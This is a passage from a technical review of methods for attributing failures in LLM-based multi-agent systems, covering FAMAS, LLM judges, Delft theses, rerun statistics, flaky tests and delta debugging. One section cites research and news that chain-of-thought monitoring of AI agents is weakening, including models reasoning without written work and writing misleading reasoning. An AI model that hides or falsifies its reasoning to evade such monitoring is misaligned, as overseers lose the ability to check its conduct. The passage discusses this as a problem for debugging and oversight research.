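Accuracy also varied with the length of the Magentic-One logs. It was lowest for logs of up to 11 steps, highest for logs of 12 to 37 steps, and lower again for longer ones. Ge and colleagues suggest that very short logs contain too little information and very long ones too much noise. But they divided only 58 logs into five groups, so each group's accuracy depends on few cases.

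### Comparison with newer judges

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Ge and colleagues gave it only simple prompts. Later methods give the judge a more structured procedure. In *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), the judge divides the run into subtasks, writes down what each should have achieved, and works backwards through the ones that fell short. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), the judge traces information back from the final failure and looks separately for loops. It then chooses among up to four candidate steps by considering whether the run would have succeeded if each one had been repaired.

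| Method | Model | Needs the correct answer | 126 short logs | 58 Magentic-One logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAMAS | Qwen2.5-72B, to process the logs | Yes | 23.8% | 41.4% |
| *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* | DeepSeek-V3.2 | No, but given it here | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | GPT-4o | No | 50.0% | 32.8% |

Both newer methods found the labelled step in about 45% of all 184 logs, compared with 29.3% for FAMAS. Liao and colleagues achieved this with GPT-4o, so the original judges' weak results were partly due to their prompts. FAMAS might also improve if a newer model extracted and grouped the actions.

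Liao and colleagues left FAMAS out of their comparison because it needs the correct answer to label the reruns. A developer who has software tests or another automatic outcome check could use that instead, but a judge can work without the correct answer or an automatic check.

### When one action covers several steps

FAMAS still has the highest figure for the Magentic-One logs, but that figure is not quite comparable with the others. A judge must give one step number, whereas FAMAS names a group of equivalent actions, which may occur at several steps, and is marked correct if the group includes the labelled action. In the fish-bag run, a single answer could cover the bad searches at both step 3 and step 21. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* nevertheless lists FAMAS's 41.4% as step accuracy.

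In a log of 30 steps, a random guess at one step has a 1 in 30 chance of being right. If an action covers five steps, guessing that action has a 1 in 6 chance. With *λ* at 0.9, that action's *α* is 16.3, so FAMAS is especially likely to choose it. This could explain some of FAMAS's advantage on the long Magentic-One logs, which leave more room for repetition. The random guesses in the comparison are for single steps, so they don't measure how often a random choice of action group would be correct.

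The step counts also differ. Ge and colleagues count 3 to 65 steps in the Magentic-One logs, whereas Liao and colleagues count 5 to 130 in the same logs. One step in Ge and colleagues' count may therefore often cover two of the benchmark's steps.

Identifying a group of steps is enough for a developer who wants to improve an agent's search queries, but a developer who wants to continue the run from just before the mistake needs to know the specific step. When an agent keeps repeating the same unresolved error, Liao and colleagues' method chooses the first occurrence, and FAMAS could do the same.

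Repetition alone also doesn't show which agent is at fault. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* treats a loop as the planner's fault if the planner keeps giving the same instruction despite repeated errors. If the planner tries new approaches but the agent carrying them out keeps failing, the fault is assigned to that agent. FAMAS has no such rule, so which agent it identifies depends on how often each agent's actions recur and how the language model groups those actions.

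### The cost of 20 reruns

FAMAS took about 105 minutes per failure on average. The table shows where the time went.

| Stage | Short log | Magentic-One log |
|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the task | 21 minutes | 136 minutes |
| Extracting the triples | 6 minutes | 103 minutes |
| Grouping the triples | 11 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total | 38 minutes | 248 minutes |

Computing the scores usually takes less than a minute. A team that already runs each task many times for testing could reuse those runs, but processing the logs of a Magentic-One task would still take nearly two hours.

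*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* reports that FAMAS uses 431,620 tokens per Magentic-One failure and 116,660 per short failure, compared with 55,085 and 19,504 for the paper's own method. Both FAMAS figures are exactly 20 times those for a judge that reads the whole log once, which suggests that they were estimated rather than measured. They may also leave out the tokens the agents use during the reruns, in which case FAMAS's actual token use is higher.

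### When every rerun fails

If none of the 20 reruns succeeds, *K*, like the standard formulas, can't distinguish the team's opening plan from a mistake the team makes in every run. *γ* is also 1 for both actions, so the ranking depends mostly on how often the agents repeat each one.

Ge and colleagues do not report how many of the 184 tasks had no successful rerun. Chen and colleagues ran the same two systems on tasks from GAIA, where CaptainAgent failed 73 of 126 and Magentic-One failed 74 of 119, or about 60% in each case. If every attempt at every task had a 60% chance of failing, 20 failures in a row would happen only about four times in 100,000. Tasks that the agents always fail will be more common than this calculation implies, because some tasks are much harder than others and FAMAS is used only on tasks that the agents have already failed once.

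FAMAS can still choose the labelled action in these cases. For example, a team may fail every time because it keeps making the same useless search, and the repetition bonus would then favour the right action. But the bonus would equally favour a progress note that the team writes several times per run.

A rerun may also fail for a different reason than the original run. When Luan and colleagues replayed one web task, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that had succeeded in the original run, returning the error code for too many requests. FAMAS would label such a rerun a failure and count its actions as evidence about the original mistake.

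When the plan and the mistake both occur in every run and every run fails, a developer can tell which one caused the failure only by changing one and seeing whether the team then succeeds. The survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) classes such interventions as a different kind of evidence from correlation.

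## What to count: roles, time windows, action sequences and reasoning

FAMAS uses a language model to decide which actions in different runs are the same, because an agent's steps, unlike a program's statements, do not match up from run to run. Anyone building a spectrum from agent runs therefore has to choose what to count.

### Too broad and too narrow

If the elements are roles, the museum team's planner, search subagent and writer all get an Ochiai score of 0.77 because all three take part in all ten runs. The ranking then can't show which is at fault. At the other extreme, each element could be the exact text of a step. The subagent rarely words a query the same way twice, so most elements would occur in only one run. Any text found only in one failed run would get Tarantula's maximum score, like the writer's misplaced decimal point, whether it is the faulty query or a harmless remark.

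"Search without the year" is useful to count because it is broad enough to recur but too specific to appear in every run. The table shows other choices.

| Element | Museum example | How often it recurs | What a high score points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Search subagent | In almost every run | An agent whose instructions or tools need checking |
| Tool | Search | In almost every run | A tool that may be unsuitable or misused |
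| Kind of tool call | Search without the year | In many runs | A specific mistake in using the tool |
| Action in a time window | Subagent searches in the first third of the run | In fewer runs | Roughly when the mistake happens |
| Action sequence | Search, repeat the search, give up | In fewer runs | How the team responds to a problem |
| Conclusion in the reasoning | "The query doesn't need the year" | Only where the agent writes it down | The mistaken belief behind an action |
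| Exact text | The query, word for word | Rarely | A single step |

Tool calls are the easiest steps to match across runs because the tool's name and inputs are structured. Subagents are easy to match if they have fixed roles. If a lead agent creates them during the run, the second subagent in one run may have a different job from the second in another, so they have to be matched by the work they were given.

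### Matching actions across runs

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* that log entries are often poor units to count. One step may contain several tool calls that make sense only together, while another contains almost nothing. Two runs that do nearly the same thing can differ in their wording, order and number of steps. The paper's new method, SkillMorph, therefore uses a language model to rewrite each run as a series of actions, with the state before and after each one.

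SkillMorph aims to improve an agent's skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that the agent loads for a particular kind of work. It scores the agent's actions rather than the instructions, because the agent loads a whole document at once and the log doesn't show which instructions it followed. A language model then traces the most suspicious actions back to the skills and files the agent consulted.

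Unlike FAMAS, SkillMorph counts an action at most once per run, so repeating a progress note doesn't raise its count. It also treats some actions in successful runs as evidence of failure. A language model looks at the few steps around each action and decides whether the action introduced an error that the agent later repaired.

In the museum example, this would apply to S1, which succeeded despite the faulty search. If the model identifies that search as an error, seven runs contain evidence of failure, and in six of them the evidence is the faulty search. No run provides evidence that the search is sound, so its Ochiai score is 6 / √(7 × 6).

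| Element | Ordinary Ochiai | Ochiai with the error in S1 counted |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Search without the year | 0.83 | 0.93 |
| Repeat the search | 0.82 | 0.76 |

The fault now ranks well above its symptom. With ordinary Ochiai, one more run that succeeded despite the fault would have moved the fault to last place, but here such a run would increase its lead. The benefit depends on the model detecting a mistake in a run that ended well.

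On software tasks that SkillMorph had not used for its revisions, the share of successful attempts rose from 75.4% with the original skills to 92.2% with the revised ones. The best competing method reached 89.4%. The improvement is only indirect evidence that the ranking was accurate, because it also depends on how well the language model rewrote the instructions.

### Roles

Three bachelor's theses from Delft University of Technology, all dated June 2026, tested other elements. The projects are small, but they show what happens when the choice of element changes.

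Nguyen (2026), in *Spectrum-based Fault Localization for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, scored the roles in HyperAgent, a team that fixes software issues. A planner delegates to a navigator that finds the relevant code, an editor that changes it and an executor that runs tests. The last three each have two helpers, which makes ten roles. Nguyen ran the team 20 times on each of five tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues with tests that check the fix.

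Nearly every role in such teams takes part in every run, so recording only whether a role took part would produce ties. Nguyen therefore gave each role a weight between 0 and 1 that rises with the number of messages it sent. In the worked example, the team failed 11 of 20 runs. A role with a weight of 1 in every run would have an Ochiai score of 0.742, and the four roles that sent messages in every run scored between 0.722 and 0.741.

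The weights barely separate these roles because they level off after the first few messages. The example's figures for the top role imply that three messages count as 0.95 of a full appearance and ten as more than 0.999. Under the steeper setting that the thesis gives as its default, even one message would count as more than 0.999.

One of the executor's helpers sent no messages in about half of the failed runs, but in only two of the nine successful ones, so the team may have failed partly because it didn't test its changes. But the formulas treat a role's presence in failed runs as suspicious, not its absence, so this helper scored only 0.50.

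To establish the correct answers, Nguyen used a language model to read each failed run and identify the roles responsible. Nguyen treated the role identified most often in a task as the correct top answer.

| Messages counted | Top role correct | Top three roles correct |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1 of 5 tasks | 1 of 5 tasks |
| Last 10% of the run | 1 or 2 of 5, depending on the formula | 0 or 1 of 5 |
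| Messages similar to the final code | 3 of 5 tasks | 0 of 5 tasks |

The best version was therefore right 60% of the time, but a different result on a single task would change that figure by 20 percentage points. Its results were the same with three formulas and with every similarity threshold from 0.3 to 0.9. Nguyen interprets this as stability, although it is surprising that such different thresholds never changed a result.

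The top-three test required all three roles to match, and a random choice of three from ten would have a 1 in 120 chance of passing. More runs did not help either. When Nguyen counted all messages, Ochiai and DStar identified the right role in two tasks using 10 or 15 runs, but in only one using all 20.

The method may also be unable to identify the responsible role in every failure with a single ranking per task. In the worked example, the judge blamed nine of the ten roles at least once. It named the most-blamed role in only five of the 11 failures, so even a perfect ranking would have put the wrong role first for the other six.

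### Time windows

An action may be harmless at one point in a run and a mistake at another. *Can Timing Localize Agent Failures?* (Schouwenaars, 2026) therefore defined each element as a combination of a role, an action and the part of the run in which the action occurred. The actions were tool calls and messages, which a language model sorted into types such as instructions, code and reports. The data came from 342 HyperAgent runs on three software tasks.

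Schouwenaars tried four ways of dividing a run into windows. Windows with a fixed number of steps easily become misaligned between runs. If the museum subagent repeats its search, every later action happens one step later and may fall into a different window. Relative windows divide every run into the same number of parts, whatever its length. The other two were overlapping windows and windows based on where one agent handed control to another.

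The score was the share of judge-identified faults that the method's top answers covered. The table compares the best relative version, which used 39 windows, with a version that ignored time.

| Method | First answer | First five answers | First ten answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window for the whole run | 1.4% | 29.2% | 34.5% |
| 39 relative windows | 27.8% | 36.9% | 52.8% |
| Random ranking, weighted by frequency | 2.9% | 14.5% | 28.7% |
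| Best possible | 31.9% | 75.1% | 91.4% |

Even a perfect first answer could cover only 31.9% of the faults, because runs of the same task failed in different ways. Relative windows came close to that limit. None of the other three window types scored above 10.0% with its first answer.

This improvement needs testing on other tasks, because Schouwenaars chose the best of many window sizes and five formulas using the same three tasks the results come from. There were also many possible elements for the number of runs. One task had 59 combinations of role and action, which with 39 windows gives up to 2,301 elements for only 96 runs.

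Much of the gain seems to come from the planner's instructions. According to the judge, these were often at fault at the very start of a run, when the plan was poor, or at the very end, when the planner stopped too early. Narrow windows isolate both moments. However, planners give instructions at the start and end of many runs, whether or not the runs fail. In the task with 96 runs, the planner averaged 4.8 instructions in failed runs and 5.8 in successful ones. Schouwenaars acknowledges that the formulas may favour this action because it is so common. Always naming the planner's instructions might work about as well, but the thesis does not test this.

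Timing helped less with another common fault, in which the editor's assistant misused the editing tool. Eight of the 14 cases happened in the first 30% of the run, but the assistant used the tool throughout, so no time window separated the bad edits from the good ones. The scoring also counted an answer as correct if it named the right role and action, even if it gave the wrong time window.

### Action sequences

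Some failures develop over several steps, such as when a reviewer finds a problem and nobody fixes it. *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Duminică, 2026) looked for short sequences of actions that are common in failed runs. Duminică used fixed rules to sort every log entry into one of eight types: request, inform, act, plan, successful check, failed check, terminate and error. Each sequence of four consecutive types counted as one element, though Duminică also tried lengths of two, three and five.

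The small vocabulary lets researchers combine runs of different tasks. Duminică used 987 existing runs from four agent systems, more than half of them from AG2. But the labels omit most of the content. A museum search with the year and one without it would both be labelled "act".

Duminică ranked the sequences with Ochiai, then used Fisher's exact test to check whether each was more common in failed runs than chance would explain, correcting for testing up to 20 sequences at once. After this correction, the top three sequences were all statistically significant for MetaGPT, a team organised like a software company. One of the top three was significant for ChatDev, and none were for HyperAgent or AG2.

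MetaGPT's top sequence was request, plan, act, failed check. It occurred in 98 of the 172 failed runs and, judging from its Ochiai score of 0.74, in only about four of the 58 successful ones. In one failed run, the team was asked to write a program that rejoins the parts of a split file. The team planned and wrote it, and the reviewer then pointed out that it could not handle a missing part.

Duminică tested whether such sequences contain the original mistake by having a language model assess the first occurrence of the top sequence in each failed run. For comparison, the model also assessed a random stretch of the same length from the same run.

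| Runs | Top sequence contains the original mistake | Random stretch contains it |
|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT, various tasks | 67 of 98 (68.4%) | 15 of 98 (15.3%) |
| AG2, various tasks | 149 of 235 (63.4%) | 49 of 235 (20.9%) |
| HyperAgent, various tasks | 2 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| HyperAgent, one repeated task | 27 of 42 (64.3%) | 0 of 42 |

These differences are large, but the comparison favours the top sequences. The judge's prompt labelled each stretch as either "the top-ranked failure-associated pattern" or a random slice. MetaGPT's top sequence also starts with a request and includes the work that follows, so its first occurrence is likely to cover an early mistake. A random stretch can come from anywhere in the run. A fairer test would hide the label and compare stretches from similar positions.

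The MetaGPT result may also be partly circular. The rules for MetaGPT label a reviewer's criticism as a failed check "on fail-path traces". If this means the same criticism gets a different label in a successful run, the sequence is associated with failure partly by definition.

Even a sound association between a sequence and failure may not explain much about the failure. In the repeated HyperAgent task, the top sequence again ended in a failed check. Successful and failed runs both reached the function that needed fixing, but the failed ones submitted changes that didn't pass the tests. The sequence shows which part of the run went wrong, but a developer still has to read that part to find out what was wrong with the change.

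### Answers supplied by a judge

All three theses used DeepSeek models to label which role, action or stretch of the run was at fault. Their percentages therefore measure agreement with a language model's labels, and language models are often wrong about failed runs. Nguyen suggests that the labels may limit the results more than the choice of what to count does.

Wrong labels can make a method look better or worse than it is. If the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the ranking, they mostly make correct answers count as wrong. But if the judge labels a symptom as the cause and the ranking puts the same symptom first, the method gets credit for a wrong answer.

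Human labels avoid some of these problems. For the coding runs used to test TrajAudit, two people labelled every failure independently and agreed well (Cohen's kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). A third person settled the remaining disputes. Wang and colleagues also had the replay check for 30 of these labels, which was not available for any of the theses.

### Reasoning as an element

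An agent can make its decisive error before it does anything unusual. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent reads a bug report at step 1 and wrongly concludes that it has to add a new function. It then opens files, edits code and runs tests, as it would in a successful run. Wang and colleagues say FAMAS misses such errors because it represents behaviour only through actions and their results. Of the 102 coding failures they studied, only six were problems with using tools or running commands. The rest arose while the agent was finding, changing or checking code, when a wrong conclusion can lead to an ordinary-looking action.

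They also tested FAMAS on these failures, using a language model to make the final choice from its ranking. It named the right step in 30.4% of cases and gave the right explanation in 28.4%. A judge that read the whole log at once named the right step less often, in 24.5% of cases, but gave the right explanation in 42.4%. This is consistent with their objection but doesn't prove it, because FAMAS had as few as three runs per task, and the two methods differed in more than their use of reasoning.

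Adding "reasoning" as a type of action does not solve the problem. Schouwenaars did this, and in the task with 96 runs, the navigator's assistant produced 40 reasoning messages in the 49 failed runs and 41 in the 47 successful ones. These counts show that the assistant reasoned at a similar rate in both groups, but not whether its conclusions differed. Duminică's rules are even coarser, labelling every HyperAgent thought as "plan" regardless of its content.

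Counting the conclusion itself, such as "treats the bug as a missing feature", would be more informative. A language model would have to group differently worded conclusions, as FAMAS does with actions, and ignore ideas that the agent considered and rejected. Under the labelling instructions for the TrajAudit runs, a step likewise counts as an error only once the agent has settled on a flawed direction.

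### When the reasoning is missing or misleading

Counting conclusions works only if the agent writes them down. Suppose the museum subagent leaves the year out of its query because it wrongly believes the year isn't needed. If it wrote this belief down every time, the belief would appear in the same runs as the faulty search and have the same Ochiai score, 0.83. If it wrote the belief down only in F1, F2 and F3, the score would fall to 0.71, below that of the harmless plan. The subagent makes the mistake equally often in both cases, but in the second, half of the occurrences are missing from the table.

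Written reasoning can also differ from the process that produced the action. The subagent might write "I will look for the official figures" before every search, good or bad. That sentence would occur in all ten runs and score no higher than the plan. The subagent could also write a plausible reason that had no effect on its choice. If that reason happened to be more common in failed runs, it would get a high score, but the subagent would still make the same search after a developer corrected it.

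This problem may be growing. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper on watching for misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning, called the approach promising but imperfect and possibly fragile. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute in December, found that many of the properties that make AI agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. One of these properties is that models need to write down intermediate work. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the report, one recent model solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. Earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

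The institute wants to catch agents that misbehave, but a developer looking for an honest mistake reads the same text. A judge loses evidence when the reasoning is missing, and may repeat a false explanation when the reasoning is misleading. These problems affect scores based on tool calls less, because an agent cannot run a search without sending the query. But if a new model writes fewer thoughts, a HyperAgent sequence of plan, act, plan, act becomes act, act, and runs from the old and new models no longer match, even if the agent makes the same tool calls.

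## Random outcomes and the number of reruns needed

Even with well-chosen elements, comparing runs can mislead because agents succeed and fail partly by luck. In a small sample, a harmless action may by chance occur mostly in failed runs. Delta debugging has a similar problem, since a replay may succeed by luck even though the cause of the failure is still present.

### Where the randomness comes from

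A language model draws each token from a range of possible ones. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. At temperature zero, the model always takes the most likely token, so the same request should always get the same reply, but often it doesn't.

In a September 2025 analysis quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab attributed differences between replies to identical requests mainly to the servers that run the models. Servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand, and the batch size slightly affects the arithmetic. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that in the lab's test, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different replies. Code that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size made all the replies identical, but added about 34% overhead.

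Small differences can change the outcome of a run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified for *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. Then one agent wrote that it would "search for" a piece of code, and the other wrote that it would "check" the source code. The first searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

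Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first 1% of the trajectory. Setting the temperature to zero delayed the divergence, in one setup from the 5th token to the 56th, but did not make the agents' success rates steadier. It can also change how the agent behaves. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, so a developer who debugs at zero may be studying failures that users rarely see.

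Other randomness comes from outside the model. *Minimizing GUI Event Traces* (Clapp, Bastani and colleagues, 2016) describes a food-delivery app that asked for the user's address on about half of its fresh installations, which changed the effect of every later tap. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists ambiguous task descriptions, timeouts and rules for retrying failed requests as other sources. When several subagents work in parallel, the order in which they finish can affect what the lead agent does next.

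The outcome check can also give different results for the same run. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) used a language model to check the results of agents that work with images and tools. When the same model checked one fixed set of trajectories three times, the success rates had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points for the two agents. Complete reruns of similar agents gave standard deviations of 1.21 and 0.70 points, so the check alone may account for much of the variation. Individual labels can also change while the overall rate stays steady, and these changes matter more when a developer is studying one task.

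| Source | How to reduce it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Record the model's replies, or use temperature zero | A changed prompt needs a new reply |
| Inference server | Run the model with code unaffected by batch size | Customers of a commercial model can't change its servers |
| Websites and tools | Record their responses, or use a frozen copy | A new query has no recorded response |
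| Timing between agents | Fix the order in which they act | The failure may not occur in that order |
| Outcome check | Use a fixed test, or repeat the check and take the majority | The check may make the same mistake every time |

Replaying a recording can reproduce an unchanged run exactly, but once a developer removes or corrects a step, the agent may do something that was not recorded. Suspiciousness scores, by contrast, depend on randomness, because they compare runs that differ, and reruns of one task differ only through randomness.

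### How many runs a score needs

Suppose an action occurs in 6 of 10 failed runs and 2 of 10 successful ones. Its Ochiai score is 0.67. Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this difference, which the Ochiai score does not. If the action is unrelated to the outcome, the eight runs that contain it are a random selection from the 20. There are 125,970 ways to choose eight runs, and 10,695 of them include at least six failures. The one-sided p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large in this direction, is therefore 0.085.

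The ten museum runs are no more conclusive. The faulty search has a p-value of 0.12, and the repeated search, which is its symptom, has a p-value of 0.07. A symptom can therefore have a lower p-value than its cause, just as it can have a higher suspiciousness score.

More runs make the same proportions more convincing:

| Runs of each outcome | Failed runs with the action | Successful runs with the action | p-value |
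|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 0.085 |
| 15 | 9 | 3 | 0.030 |
| 20 | 12 | 4 | 0.011 |
| 30 | 18 | 6 | 0.0017 |
| 35 | 21 | 7 | 0.0007 |

Fifteen runs of each outcome would be enough to meet the usual significance threshold of 0.05 if the developer were testing only this action. But a spectrum may contain dozens of actions. If 40 harmless actions each have a 5% chance of meeting the threshold, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one meets it is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%.

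The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 40 actions, the threshold becomes 0.00125. Thirty runs of each outcome are slightly too few to reach it, but 35 are enough. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/40, the second smallest with twice that, and so on, then flags every action up to the last one that passes. This limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged actions, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

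The table also assumes that the sample matches the true proportions, but real samples will often show a smaller difference. By a standard approximation, an 80% chance of detecting this action requires about 23 successful and 23 failed runs for a single test, or about 48 of each for one of 40 tests with the Bonferroni correction. A team that succeeds 40% of the time would need about 120 runs to collect 48 successes, which would take nearly 14 hours at the pace of Ge and colleagues' Magentic-One reruns. A team that succeeds 10% of the time would need about 480 runs.

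A ranking from fewer runs can still be useful as a list of places to look. In Abreu and colleagues' experiments on small programs, rankings improved little beyond about six failed and 20 successful runs. A developer needs the larger numbers for evidence that an association isn't due to chance.

Checking whether a fix has improved the agent in general can take even more runs. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of two percentage points on their 500-task benchmark typically takes nine runs of the whole benchmark for each version of the agent. Detecting a gain of one point takes 36 runs, because halving the difference quadruples the number of runs.

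### Suspiciousness scores and flaky tests

A flaky test sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Gruber and Fraser (2023), in *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization*, found that 80.3% of the flaky tests they examined executed different statements from run to run. As a result, the ranking of suspicious statements can change each time the tests run.

In Gruber and Fraser's example, a function picks a random number and returns one text if the number is below 50 and another otherwise. A test that expects the first text fails about half the time. The line that returns the second text runs in every failure, but the cause is the earlier random choice. Gruber and Fraser therefore count a statement as covered by a flaky test only if every run of the test executed it, because the source of the randomness must come before the runs diverge. They then compare flaky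 tests with stable ones.

On 101 flaky tests from 48 Python projects, a developer would find the fault after inspecting an average of 3.5% of the code, an 18.7% improvement over ordinary scoring. For 55.6% of the tests, the fault was among the ten highest-ranked statements. *What Made This Test Flake?* (2022) looked for the responsible class, a larger unit of code, and ranked it first in 26% of cases and in the top five in 47%.

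This rule would not work for the museum team because it would discard the faulty search, which occurs in only six of the ten runs, and keep the harmless plan, which occurs in all of them. In a program, the faulty line runs every time and produces a random value, whereas an agent's random choice may itself be the mistake. The rule could still help a developer find an ambiguous instruction that all the runs share, but runs that diverge in their first 1% have little else in common.

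The damage from flaky results also depends on how a method uses them. *FlakiMe* (Cordy, 2019) added random failures to test suites. A 5% failure rate changed mutation scores, which measure how many planted faults a test suite detects, by only 2% to 4%. The same rate prevented an automatic repair tool from fixing half of the programs it was tried on. A mutation score averages over many results, whereas a repair tool can reject a correct fix because of a single false failure. Delta debugging is similarly vulnerable because each result determines what it tests next.

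### Wrong verdicts in delta debugging

Suppose the failure recurs in 70% of replays when its cause is present, close to the 68% that Luan and colleagues measured when they restarted failed runs. The ddmin algorithm replays each subset three times and counts the failure as persisting if at least one replay fails. All three replays of a subset that contains the cause will succeed with probability 0.3³, or 2.7%. Over 60 tests of such subsets, the chance of at least one wrong verdict is 1 − 0.973⁶⁰, or about 81%.

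After this mistake, ddmin keeps items it could have removed, so the result may be larger than necessary. Six tries per subset would reduce the chance of any such mistake to about 4%. However, more tries also give the agent more opportunities to fail for an unrelated reason. If the agent fails in 10% of replays even without the cause, and the outcome check doesn't distinguish these failures from the original one, ddmin may discard the cause and continue searching among irrelevant items.

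Requiring several failures controls both kinds of mistake:

| Failures needed to conclude that the failure persists | Cause present, but judged absent | Cause absent, but judged present |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 try | 30% | 10% |
| 1 in 3 tries | 2.7% | 27% |
| 1 in 6 tries | 0.07% | 47% |
| 4 in 10 tries | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| 8 in 20 tries | 0.13% | 0.04% |

The last rule is reliable but would take up to 1,200 replays for 60 subsets. Sequential testing needs fewer because it checks the evidence after every replay. In this example, a failure is seven times as likely with the cause present as without it (70% against 10%), while a success is a third as likely (30% against 90%). Starting from even odds, each failure multiplies the odds that the cause is present by seven, and each success divides them by three. If testing of a subset stops when the odds reach 1,000 to 1 either way, four failures or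 seven successes in a row are enough. The average is fewer than ten replays per subset.

*Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of updating to find the code change that broke a test at Google. The method assigns a probability to each change being responsible, and another to the test being flaky and no change being responsible. Suppose there are three changes, all four possibilities start at 25%, and the test fails by chance 20% of the time. If the test fails on the version with only the first change, that change's probability rises to 62.5%, and a second failure raises it to 89%. If the test passes even once on that version, the probability falls to zero.

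About 40% of the 13,600 cases studied had no responsible change. The method was more accurate than ordinary binary search, even when binary search repeated its tests. Most of the advantage came from recognising flaky failures. When there was a responsible change, the difference was small, about 97.5% against 96.1%. A search for an agent's faulty step could likewise include the possibility that the run failed by chance. However, one successful run would not be enough to rule out a step, because an agent can succeed despite a mistake, as the museum team did in S1.

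### Failure rates instead of yes or no

These calculations assume that a subset produces the failure either 70% or 10% of the time. Removing part of an agent's context might instead reduce the rate to 40%, so whoever runs the search has to choose a threshold rate above which the same failure counts as persisting.

Clapp and colleagues used such a threshold to shorten random sequences of 500 taps on Android apps. They wanted the shortest sequence that reliably reached a chosen screen, and accepted a shorter version only if it reached that screen in at least 18 of 20 tries. The search could therefore reject a version after three misses. On 28 targets in seven popular apps, the shortened sequences averaged between four and five taps. A typical search took 16 to 18 hours, even with 15 simulated phones running in parallel.

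The result is only approximately 1-minimal, because telling a sequence that works 90% of the time from one that works 89.9% of the time would take an enormous number of tries. Mistakes also build up over a search. Clapp and colleagues estimate that an accepted sequence has a better than 95% chance of having a true success rate of at least 85%. After 20 such decisions, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that all of them were right. They therefore tested each final sequence another 20 times. Most did well, but one sequence of 23 taps worked only 11 times.

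Ordinary delta debugging tries each version once. When run on the shortened sequences, it removed more taps in eight of the 28 cases, but the average success rate in those cases fell from 17.25 out of 20 to 9.38. It had accepted shorter sequences that worked once by luck.

*Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) applies a similar approach to elevator-control software and a simulated robot. The basic method runs each shortened test 30 times. It uses Fisher's exact test to check that the failure is about as frequent as in the original test, and also checks that the failure's characteristics are similar. A second method uses fewer runs. It runs each shortened test once and continues if the failure looks similar. It repeats the test 30 times only when the single run doesn't reproduce the failure or when the search is about to finish.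 If the shortened test proves unreliable, the method returns to an earlier version of the test.

The version designed to reduce computation had a lower median running time in all nine scenarios, though the difference was statistically significant in only three. The shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. Valle and colleagues suggest that this is because shorter tests leave fewer opportunities for irrelevant random events. The search may also contribute, because it rejects shortened tests that fail less often but keeps those that fail more often. Replays that start late in an agent's run could also reproduce failures more often, since fewer random choices remain.

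It helps to measure how often the original failure recurs before starting a search. V8's *Flake bisect*, a tool for the JavaScript engine used in Chrome, first works out how many repetitions it needs to reproduce a flaky failure reliably, and stops if it can't reach enough confidence. An agent failure that recurs once in 50 replays may likewise need too many replays to reduce this way.

### Tasks that always end the same way

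Suspiciousness scores compare failed runs with successful ones, so repeated runs of a single task are useful only if some fail and others succeed.

With five attempts per task, one agent using DeepSWE-preview in Bjarnason and colleagues' study solved 52.9% of tasks at least once and 15.5% every time, so 37.4% had mixed outcomes. A stronger agent using Devstral-2 solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so 27.1% had mixed outcomes. The share was much lower in Shen and colleagues' experiments, where 21 of 150 coding tasks (14%) had mixed outcomes.

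More attempts will produce occasional successes on some of the other tasks. An agent that succeeds 10% of the time has a 59% chance of failing all of five attempts, but only a 12% chance of failing all of 20. But a single success is weak evidence. Even an action that occurs in all 19 failures and not in the one success has a p-value of 1/20, or 0.05. With two successes in 20 runs, the lowest possible p-value is 1/190, and with three it is 1/1,140, which is low enough for 40 tests with the Bonferroni correction.

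When a task always fails, a developer could add slightly different versions of it. The museum team might answer the same question about other museums, or receive a page that lists only the 2019 total. If some versions succeed, they can show that the plan and other shared actions don't rule out success.

But variants can make harmless actions look suspicious. Suppose the original task fails ten times out of ten, and each time the subagent opens an archive page that has no effect on the answer. An easier variant has no archive page and succeeds nine times out of ten. Opening the archive then occurs in 10 of 11 failed runs and none of the nine successful ones, which gives it an Ochiai score of 0.95 and a p-value of 0.00006. More runs would strengthen this false association, because the subagent opens the archive only in the harder version of the task.

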